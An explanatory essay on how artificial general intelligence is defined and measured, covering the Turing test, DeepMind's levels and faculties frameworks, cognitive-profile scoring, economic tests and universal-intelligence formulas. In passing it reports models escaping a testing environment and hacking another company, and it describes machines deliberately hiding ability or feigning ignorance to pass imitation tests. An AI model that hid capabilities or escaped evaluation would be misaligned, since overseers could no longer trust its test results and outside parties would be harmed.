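# Measuring artificial general intelligence without agreed criteria, and the ethics of testing machines that may outsmart people

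## What a test of artificial general intelligence is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad ability at or above the human level. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow systems such as chess programs, which may beat every living player but can do nothing else. Researchers disagree about how broad the ability has to be, how high it has to reach and which humans to compare it with, so they also disagree about how to test for it. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) concede at the start of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, that the field has no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI.

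A test of AGI is supposed to turn an argument about what "AGI" means into a finding that people can act on. Whether it can depends largely on choices people make before testing begins.

### Turing's game and the history of the term

The idea of testing whether machines are intelligent is older than the term "artificial general intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" and called it "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He argued that if ordinary usage determined the meaning of "think", the question would have to be answered by something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. He proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A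 machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes.

The exchange gave Turing a procedure with a score, but he saw a problem with it. A machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and so lose the game. Turing thought this objection very strong, and answered only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play well. Passing is therefore strong evidence that a machine thinks, but failing is almost no evidence that it doesn't. This first proposed test also faced the opposite objection, that it would pass a machine that doesn't think. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson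 had argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that another person thinks either.

Critics of Turing's imitation game could say that the interrogator would identify the machine by setting it arithmetic problems, since it would never get one wrong. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. Passing his test therefore meant hiding an ability, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure the most a system can do.

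The term "artificial general intelligence" came much later. Its earliest known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland warned that fully automated arms production would destabilise a confrontation between equal powers. He defined advanced AGI as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They had to be able to replace people in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Burnell and colleagues omit the words "industrial or military" when they quote this definition, which makes it read more like a statement about minds.

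Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's phrase. The term now in use comes from a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited on powerful, broadly able AI. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the provisional title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so"; Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, say 2001. The book described AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems new to them. This description does not mention jobs or compare machines with humans. A tester who followed it would therefore give a machine unfamiliar problems rather than put it to work in a factory or a headquarters,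 as a tester who followed Gubrud would.

Goertzel himself did not love the term "artificial general intelligence". He pointed out that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody fully knows what "intelligence" means. Legg and a co-author had collected more than seventy definitions of it.

Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) traces how the term narrowed from any task a human can do, including making coffee and fixing cars, to tasks a human can do at a computer, and then to most of the "economically valuable" computer tasks. The definitions narrowed as robotics lagged behind software. Meanwhile, Musser (2026) reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that many people began to use the term for superhuman ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that this confuses two separate dimensions, ability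 and generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, were general but barely articulate.

### From a concept to a decision

To act on the concept of AGI, people turn it into a definition, the definition into a test, the test result into a verdict, and the verdict into a decision. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has long defined its goal as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). A tester has to decide which jobs count, whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, which workers to compare the system with, and how large a lead counts as outperforming them. The definition doesn't specify any of this, so two honest testers could choose differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

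Every benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, involves the same steps on a smaller scale. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as an example. GSM8K's makers wanted to measure a phenomenon, multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task they chose was to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and their metric was exact match. The score supports a claim about the phenomenon if each step is sound.

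Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of the benchmarks were for abilities more modest than AGI, such as reasoning or writing code.

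The people who use a test's results want different things from it. Researchers use results to decide which changes to a model count as improvements and where to look next, so they need to know where a system is weak. Investors need some idea of what the system will earn, and Musser credits the term AGI with directing trillions of dollars. Parties to a contract need to know when AGI has arrived. The clearest example is the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could once decide that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. Terms OpenAI published in October 2025 gave the decision to an independent expert panel and kept a revenue-sharing agreement running until that panel verified AGI. Microsoft's stake in the company was then worth about $135 billion. The arrangement did not last. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*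 (Siegler, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was telling reporters that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and was a "gray, fuzzy thing".

Governments are in a weaker position than a contracting partner. In the United States, official review of a new model before release is voluntary, and Europe has no pre-release check (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Officials therefore depend heavily on what companies agree to show them. The public learns the verdict last and in the least detail, usually from a headline, even though people's jobs and safety depend on it. Some researchers doubt that the verdict is worth having. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that he did not think it mattered whether models were generally intelligent, because attempts to measure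 general ability do little to clarify what people can use the models for.

### The vocabulary of evaluation

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it does. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Leaked questions also weaken validity, since a system that was trained on the answers may be recalling them rather than reasoning. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend held-out tests, whose tasks stay private.

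A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the machine. They would report the share of that sample that the system outperforms. The choice of group matters because a system could beat the median adult on contract law questions and still do far worse than a practising lawyer. Fewer than a third of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared models with any human baseline.

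Saturation sets in when the best systems score so close to a test's ceiling that the test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on it. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best model, divide it by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, and compute an index

S = exp(−R²),

which approaches 1 as the gap sinks into the noise. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth 94%. The index is then about 0.91, in their top category. Had the fifth model scored 85%, it would be about 0.003.

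By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed saturation, and older ones showed more of it. But this count depends heavily on the method of estimating noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions in their estimate, so 10,000 questions count as 100. If all 10,000 counted, the one-point gap in the example above would give an index close to zero. When they tried the full count on their own data, the ranking of benchmarks mostly held (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. Their results are therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

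The harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can use during a test. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own harness. Published scores usually identify the model but not the harness.

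Examples like this can exaggerate how much the harness matters. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fits a statistical model to scores across many benchmarks and finds that the spread between the best and worst models is about five times the spread between the best and worst harnesses. But an average can hide large effects in particular pairings of model and harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that no harness led consistently and that which one scored higher depended on the model. A thirty-point lead is therefore probably due to the model, while a five-point lead could be due to either the model or the harness.

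Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a system to show its full ability. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a harness that scored 19.1% when testers connected it to the benchmark with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one. A tester who stopped at the first figure would have reported a weak system. Low scores are therefore harder to interpret than high ones, because a low score may show only that these testers did not elicit an ability the system has. A high score shows that the system can do the task, provided the answers have not leaked.

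A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, and a separate kind of test measures its tendencies, or what it is inclined to do. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but refuse nearly every request for one. Burnell and colleagues limit their framework to ability and exclude tendencies, such as willingness to take risks, though they consider both necessary for decisions about release. Definitions of AGI are nearly always about ability, although much of what people fear from AGI also concerns tendency.

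### Two problems

Rival definitions of AGI call for different tests. Thermometers of different designs agree because they all respond to temperature, but nobody has shown that tests of AGI respond to a single quantity, and the history of the term gives little reason to expect it. Musser notes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, and that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Better measurement alone will not settle this disagreement, because even a flawless test of how quickly a system learns new tasks would not show whether it can do most paid work, or vice versa.

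The other problem is that testing a very capable system carries its own risks. Testers who want to find out whether a model can break into computers have to give it computers to break into, and they may have to switch off the protections that would normally stop it. The test can then harm people who never agreed to take part. It can also involve deceiving its subjects, and publishing the results can teach someone how to do damage. A reassuring result can be wrong, leading people to rely on a dangerous system.

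All of this already applies to existing models. Brockman marked the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). It also helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a capability test had escaped the test environment and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026).

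## Definitions that compare machines with people

Most definitions of AGI compare machines with people, because people are the only example of general intelligence that anyone has been able to study. The test needed depends on whether the machine is being compared with a stranger at another keyboard, someone skilled at the task, an educated adult, or the person an employer would otherwise hire.

### Conversation

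In Turing's imitation game, a machine passes if interrogators misidentify it at least as often as they misidentify a man posing as a woman. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) that the organisers of a 2014 event instead based their pass mark on Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. The organisers announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed. Researchers now mostly use 50%, the score an interrogator would get by guessing.

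Some language models have met that standard. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side, then said which was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, and in 36% without that persona.

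Temtsin and colleagues got almost the opposite result by following Turing's text more closely. They seated players in separate rooms at a New Zealand university, set no time limit and ran both versions of the game 37 times each. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, in 36 games, but told the man from the woman in only 16. The machine fooled interrogators once, and would have had to fool them about 21 times to pass on Turing's terms.

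Temtsin and colleagues' data give little support to their suggestion that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. The length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right, and all four games that ended within five minutes ended in a correct identification. Interrogators chose when to stop, however, so these results don't show how a time limit would have affected them. Jones and Bergen also repeated their experiment with 15-minute games. According to Temtsin and colleagues' summary, interrogators correctly identified GPT-5 with a persona in 41% of those games. The New Zealand interrogators correctly identified men posing as women in 43% of games, so GPT-5 might have passed by Turing's own comparison, if the two groups of players were similar enough. The model and its instructions seem more likely than the time limit to explain the difference. Temtsin and colleagues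 had told GPT-4-Turbo to reply in formal language, which is not how most students chat.

A model can also pass more easily in a small experiment, because Jones and Bergen count it as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. GPT-4.5 without its persona passed with the online participants, winning 42% of 76 games, but failed with the undergraduates, winning 28% of 65. With more games, a 42% win rate would probably have failed too. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by checking that interrogators could tell people from a much weaker program, and by testing whether win rates were significantly above 50%. GPT-4.5 with its persona met that harder standard in both groups.

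A machine can pass either because its text contains no clues that a machine wrote it or because the interrogator misses them. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities using written answers to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. More than 3,800 people each saw pairs of answers, one from a person and one from a model, and tried to pick out either the human or the AI answer. On a sensitivity scale where zero means guessing, their score fell from 1.36 with GPT-4's answers to 0.77 with GPT-5's when they looked for the AI, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they looked for the human. Yet a simple statistical model that used features such as typos and punctuation distinguished GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-5, acting as a judge, scored about 2 on the sensitivity scale.

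So the clues were still in the text, but people missed them. They couldn't ask follow-up questions, as an interrogator in a live game can. Still, the experiment shows that a pass may reflect the limits of the judge, and a better interrogator could fail the same machine.

Interrogators also spend little time testing the abilities that AGI is supposed to involve. In Jones and Bergen's games, 61% of conversations included small talk and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who noticed that one witness didn't know something and concluded that this was the human. A machine with no gaps in its general knowledge therefore has to feign ignorance to pass, much as Turing's machine had to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

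The imitation game handles ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, worst. Jones and Bergen included it as their weak program, and it won 23% of its games. GPT-4o, a large language model playing without a persona, won 21%. A measure of general ability ought to separate these two by a wide margin. The game instead measures whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, which Jones and Bergen consider important because such machines could replace people in some jobs and deceive them in others.

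### Levels of performance and generality

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) considered whether a machine can think to be a separate question from what it can do, and they wanted to measure only what it can do. Their DeepMind framework, Levels of AGI, has no single threshold for AGI. It rates how well a system does a task compared with people (performance) and the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard (generality).

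| Level | Performance required | Examples limited to narrow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
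| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

Morris and colleagues require a general system to reach a given level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills or knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, they placed ChatGPT and its rivals at "Emerging AGI" and placed no system at any higher general level. They think "Competent AGI" best matches what most other people have meant by AGI.

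These percentiles are stricter than they look because "skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. For example, testers would compare a system's written English only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The comparison group changes with each task, and hardly anyone is as good as the median lawyer at law, the median chemist at chemistry and the median translator at translation. So even to qualify as Competent AGI, a system would have to do more than almost any individual could.

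Morris and colleagues describe the test their levels require but do not provide one. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, chosen for their value to people rather than for ease of scoring. A system would only have to show that it can do the tasks, since requiring deployment would introduce legal and social obstacles unrelated to ability. They reason that if the system passes most of the tasks, including new ones, testers can treat it as general because any failures they haven't found are probably too unusual to matter.

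Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They also write that testers can show a system is not an AGI simply by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. A system that does nearly everything well but fails at a few easy tasks could therefore count as an AGI by the first standard but not by the second.

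The table classes systems as either narrow or general, though most fall somewhere between a chess program and a person. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers a graded scale of generality instead. The two columns have also confused readers. Morris and colleagues put language models in both, as competent on a few tasks such as short essays and as emerging across the whole range, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that they rated current systems as competent narrow AI and not as any level of AGI. The label "Emerging AGI" adds to the confusion because it can mean either a kind of AGI or something that isn't AGI yet.

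DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, is hard to place on the levels. Morris and colleagues rate it as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But by their own rule they should compare it with people who have the skill, and drawing better than most people does not mean drawing better than 90% of illustrators. It also drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, a mistake that a mediocre illustrator would rarely make. If the framework's own inventors can slip from one comparison group to another, other testers will too, especially for skills such as drawing or persuasion, where nobody can say exactly who has them.

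### Cognitive profiles

A tester can list the mental abilities people use to do tasks instead of listing the tasks themselves. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The comparison is explicitly with one such adult rather than with the combined knowledge and skills of all educated adults. This standard is therefore closer to what one person can do than the standard in *Levels of AGI*, which compares AI with a group of specialists that changes with the task.

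Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of test results. The psychologists used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on another, the method groups the two under a shared ability. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad domains from the theory, divided each into narrower abilities and gave each domain 10% of the total score. Under their definition, a machine that scores 100% is an AGI.

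| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding to it | 2% | 4% |
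| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spot what is wrong with an image | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy text against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Newer models would score differently, but these scores show how uneven the tested models were. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can hide such a gap, since a machine could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Equal weights also produce some odd results, such as making the ability to draw circles quickly with a mouse worth 1%, half as much as calculus.

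GPT-5's score of 57% is on a scale where 100% stands for someone who has mastered every domain, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge is more than a college degree guarantees. The score doesn't mean that GPT-5 beat 57% of educated adults. Graders work through the tasks by hand and decide whether the machine can do them, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different estimates. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier efforts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance and do not cover the whole of human cognition.

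Burnell and colleagues' framework, which DeepMind published in March 2026, has ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers first give the system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, with independent checks on the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they plot where the system falls in the human distribution on each faculty, showing the uncertainty in each estimate. They publish this profile without combining it into one score.

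That makes the human comparison much firmer, at least in principle. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems and give no scores for real ones, because many of the tests don't exist yet. The gaps were largest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, which make up half of the list. Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 competition to fill these gaps.

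Burnell and colleagues write that a system which lags behind humans on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means scoring below the human median, most people also lag on at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would score above the median on all ten ((1/2)^10 = 1/1,024). Abilities are positively correlated in people, so the true share would be higher, but still well under half. A machine could therefore fall short of this standard while having a better profile than most people in the sample.

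A harder case for both frameworks is whether a model has long-term memory if it forgets everything between sessions but can write notes to a file and read them later. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably give it little credit, because they describe similar workarounds, such as feeding the model a huge amount of text each time or letting it search a database, as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and might give it a high score for memory. They admit that this is like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. But people also rely on diaries and calendars, and an employer who needs someone to remember last week's meeting may not care whether they use notes to do it.

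### Using human tests on machines

Psychologists have spent decades designing tests that isolate one ability from another. Such tests could be useful for machines, because a machine may solve an ordinary benchmark task by using a strength to compensate for a weakness. But a test that measures an ability in people may measure something else in a machine.

The first difficulty is that tests designed for people rely on patterns among people's abilities. A psychologist who gives someone a vocabulary test also learns something about their knowledge of other words and their reading, because vocabulary and reading tend to go together in people. They may not in a machine. In Hendrycks and colleagues' results, GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for questions about letters, such as which letter is missing from "do_r". Any adult who can write a clear essay can answer that. GPT-4 struggled because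 language models take in text in chunks rather than letter by letter. Its ability to write essays didn't imply the basic skills that the same ability implies in a person.

Some evidence, however, suggests that machines may have a general factor of intelligence, as people do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found many AI capabilities to be highly correlated with the amount of computing used in a model's initial training, so these capabilities tend to rise together. But the correlation could also arise because developers who spend more on training improve many separate abilities at once. Psychologists have a technical meaning for general intelligence, based on what scores on different tests have in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about the term largely without using the psychological literature.

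Human tests can also leave out the abilities most worth checking in a machine. A question that everybody answers correctly is useless for comparing people, so test designers tend to drop it. Almost every adult can remember meeting someone yesterday, so there is little reason to test healthy adults on this, but a machine may fail at it. Burnell and colleagues therefore want some tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues added several abilities of this kind, including remembering a user's preferences from one conversation to the next.

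Access to tools also complicates the comparison. A question about the Congress of Vienna tests memory when a person answers it in an exam room, but it tests search when a system answers it with internet access. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the human sample the same tools, which makes the comparison fair but means that the test no longer measures memory in either group.

Morris and colleagues had already warned that psychological tests may lack construct validity for computers and that researchers need to check each test before using it. A high score shows that a machine can do the task, but testers have to establish separately whether it has the wider ability that the task indicates in people. They can, for example, change the wording and format of the questions or check whether the score predicts how the machine performs in real use. Burnell and colleagues concede that the evidence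 linking the faculties they list to real-world performance has yet to be gathered.

### Paid work

Some definitions compare machines with people by their ability to do jobs. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most "economically valuable work". In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a similar "employment test", in which machines with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the share of these jobs that machines can do acceptably. Unlike OpenAI's definition, Nilsson's test requires only acceptable work and tracks progress by degree instead of setting a threshold.

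OpenAI compares AI with workers but doesn't say which ones. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's threshold at about their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd interprets OpenAI's definition as asking whether you would rather hire an AI than a human for almost any job. An employer might prefer an AI that is only as good as an average worker if it is much cheaper, or reject a highly capable one because customers want to deal with a person.

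Work is a convenient measure because people already put a price on it and don't have to agree on what intelligence is. But Morris and colleagues note that some abilities have no clear economic value, and that the definition seems to require companies to deploy a system before anyone can say whether it qualifies. The law might bar a machine from doing a doctor's work even if it were able to. Hendrycks and colleagues separate AGI from economic value because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

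Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested an economic test with a much simpler score. An AI is given $100,000 and passes if it turns the money into $1 million within several months. This would test long-term planning in the open world, but it would also reward anything that makes money. Morris and colleagues worry that a system with profit as its only target might pursue it in harmful ways.

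Researchers have started to build benchmarks from paid work. Burnell and colleagues cite two from 2025 as examples of tests that can help predict economic effects. In GDPval, by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, experienced professionals from 44 occupations supply tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compare a model's output with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika and colleagues, uses whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video animation, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. At release, the best model matched or beat the experts on nearly half of the GDPval tasks, while the best AI agent completed fewer than 3% of the freelance projects acceptably. Both figures are far out of date, but the gap between them still shows how much results depend on which work the testers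 pick and what they count as success.

Such benchmarks can show whether a machine's report, spreadsheet or design is as good as a professional's, and whether this is becoming more common. Further evidence is needed to support a claim about "most economically valuable work". A job also involves noticing that a report is needed, getting information from a reluctant colleague and dealing with a complaint a month later. Benchmarks that start with clear instructions leave this out, so they provide little evidence of whether a machine is "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's definition requires. Testers would also need a representative sample of all paid work, weighted by economic value, whereas these benchmarks concentrate on work that people can do at a computer. It is uncertain whether physical work should count. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company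 closed its robotics division in 2021, but the definition's wording doesn't exclude it.

The economic definition is hardest to apply to work that machines have already taken over. People once did arithmetic for a living. Computers now do nearly all of it, so cheaply that hardly anyone would list it as valuable human work. The same could happen to other jobs as AI improves, while people move into new ones that machines cannot yet do. A system that outperforms people at most paid work in 2026 might then fall short in 2036, with the same abilities, because the jobs have changed.

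## Definitions based on learning, and the case against any definition

A system may do well at a task only because its developers trained it on millions of similar ones. Its score then doesn't measure how well it would handle unfamiliar problems, and that ability is much of what people mean by "general". Some researchers therefore define intelligence by how well a system learns, and have tried to express this definition as a formula.

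### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reduced many informal definitions to one idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, whether a program, an animal or a person pressing keys. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The reward tells the agent what its goal is, much as food does for a rat that can't understand instructions. The agent's score is

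Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and that never pays out more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on which computer has to run the program, so Legg and Hutter first pick one, the "reference machine".
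- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

The agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in. Any reward it misses while finding out is lost, so fast learners score higher. The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is right to expect 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

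Suppose E contained only three environments: a game that rewards pressing the same button every time, a game that rewards alternating between two buttons, and chess. A simple learning program masters both button games after a few tries but can't play chess. A chess program plays chess perfectly and can do nothing else. This table uses invented program lengths to keep the numbers manageable.

| Environment | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
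|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button | 0.9 | 0 | 2^(−2) = 1/4 | 2^(−4) = 1/16 |
| Alternating buttons | 0.8 | 0 | 2^(−3) = 1/8 | 2^(−5) = 1/32 |
| Chess | 0 | 1 | 2^(−10) = 1/1,024 | 2^(−1) = 1/2 |

On machine A, the learner scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.325, and the chess program scores about 0.001. Legg and Hutter intended this kind of result. They cite IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as a system that excels at one complex task but has very little universal intelligence.

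Machine B is a computer with the rules of chess built in as a single command. Describing chess now takes one bit, and describing anything else takes longer than before. The learner's score falls to about 0.08 and the chess program's rises to 0.5, although neither program has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change how agents rank. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. But a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

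Hutter later helped to show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment where the agent's first action leads either to full reward for ever or to none. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, an agent's score depends almost entirely on that one action. They prove that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

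Leike and Hutter agree that researchers should consider such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for which machines are natural. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, thought that a useful test was still possible and chose a very simple machine for their first attempt. They suggested that a more complex machine should resemble the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. That seems sensible, but it requires researchers to decide which problems matter, and the formula was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

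Even with an agreed machine, nobody could calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every string of bits. If one could, a programmer could add a few lines that make it search through all strings in order and print the first one whose K is above a million. The whole program might be only ten thousand bits long, so the string's K would be at most ten thousand, which is a contradiction. Testers can put an upper limit on K by finding a short program, but they have no general method for showing that a shorter one doesn't exist. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that is computable because it also counts running time.

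The weighting also makes the score depend almost entirely on performance in environments with a complexity below 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex than that, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out. An agent could therefore score well with little ability to cope with anything as complicated as an office.

The formula also doesn't specify what score would count as AGI. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't refer to people, and they admit they don't know how a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, so they consider it possible that people would do no better than some existing learning algorithms. Anyone using the score to test for AGI would have to add a human baseline.

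### Skill-acquisition efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, takes human beings as its starting point. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so it makes sense to talk about general fitness, but no amount of fitness would let anyone survive on the surface of Venus. Chollet thinks human minds are general in the same limited way. For example, people are remarkably good at finding short routes between points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. A test therefore has to specify a range of tasks, and Chollet argues that the tasks people can do are the only range anyone can currently assess meaningfully.

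Chollet's other main claim is that skill is not intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill by writing the solution into the system or giving it unlimited practice. OpenAI's program Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

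Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills, after accounting for what it knew already and how much practice it had. Simplified, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

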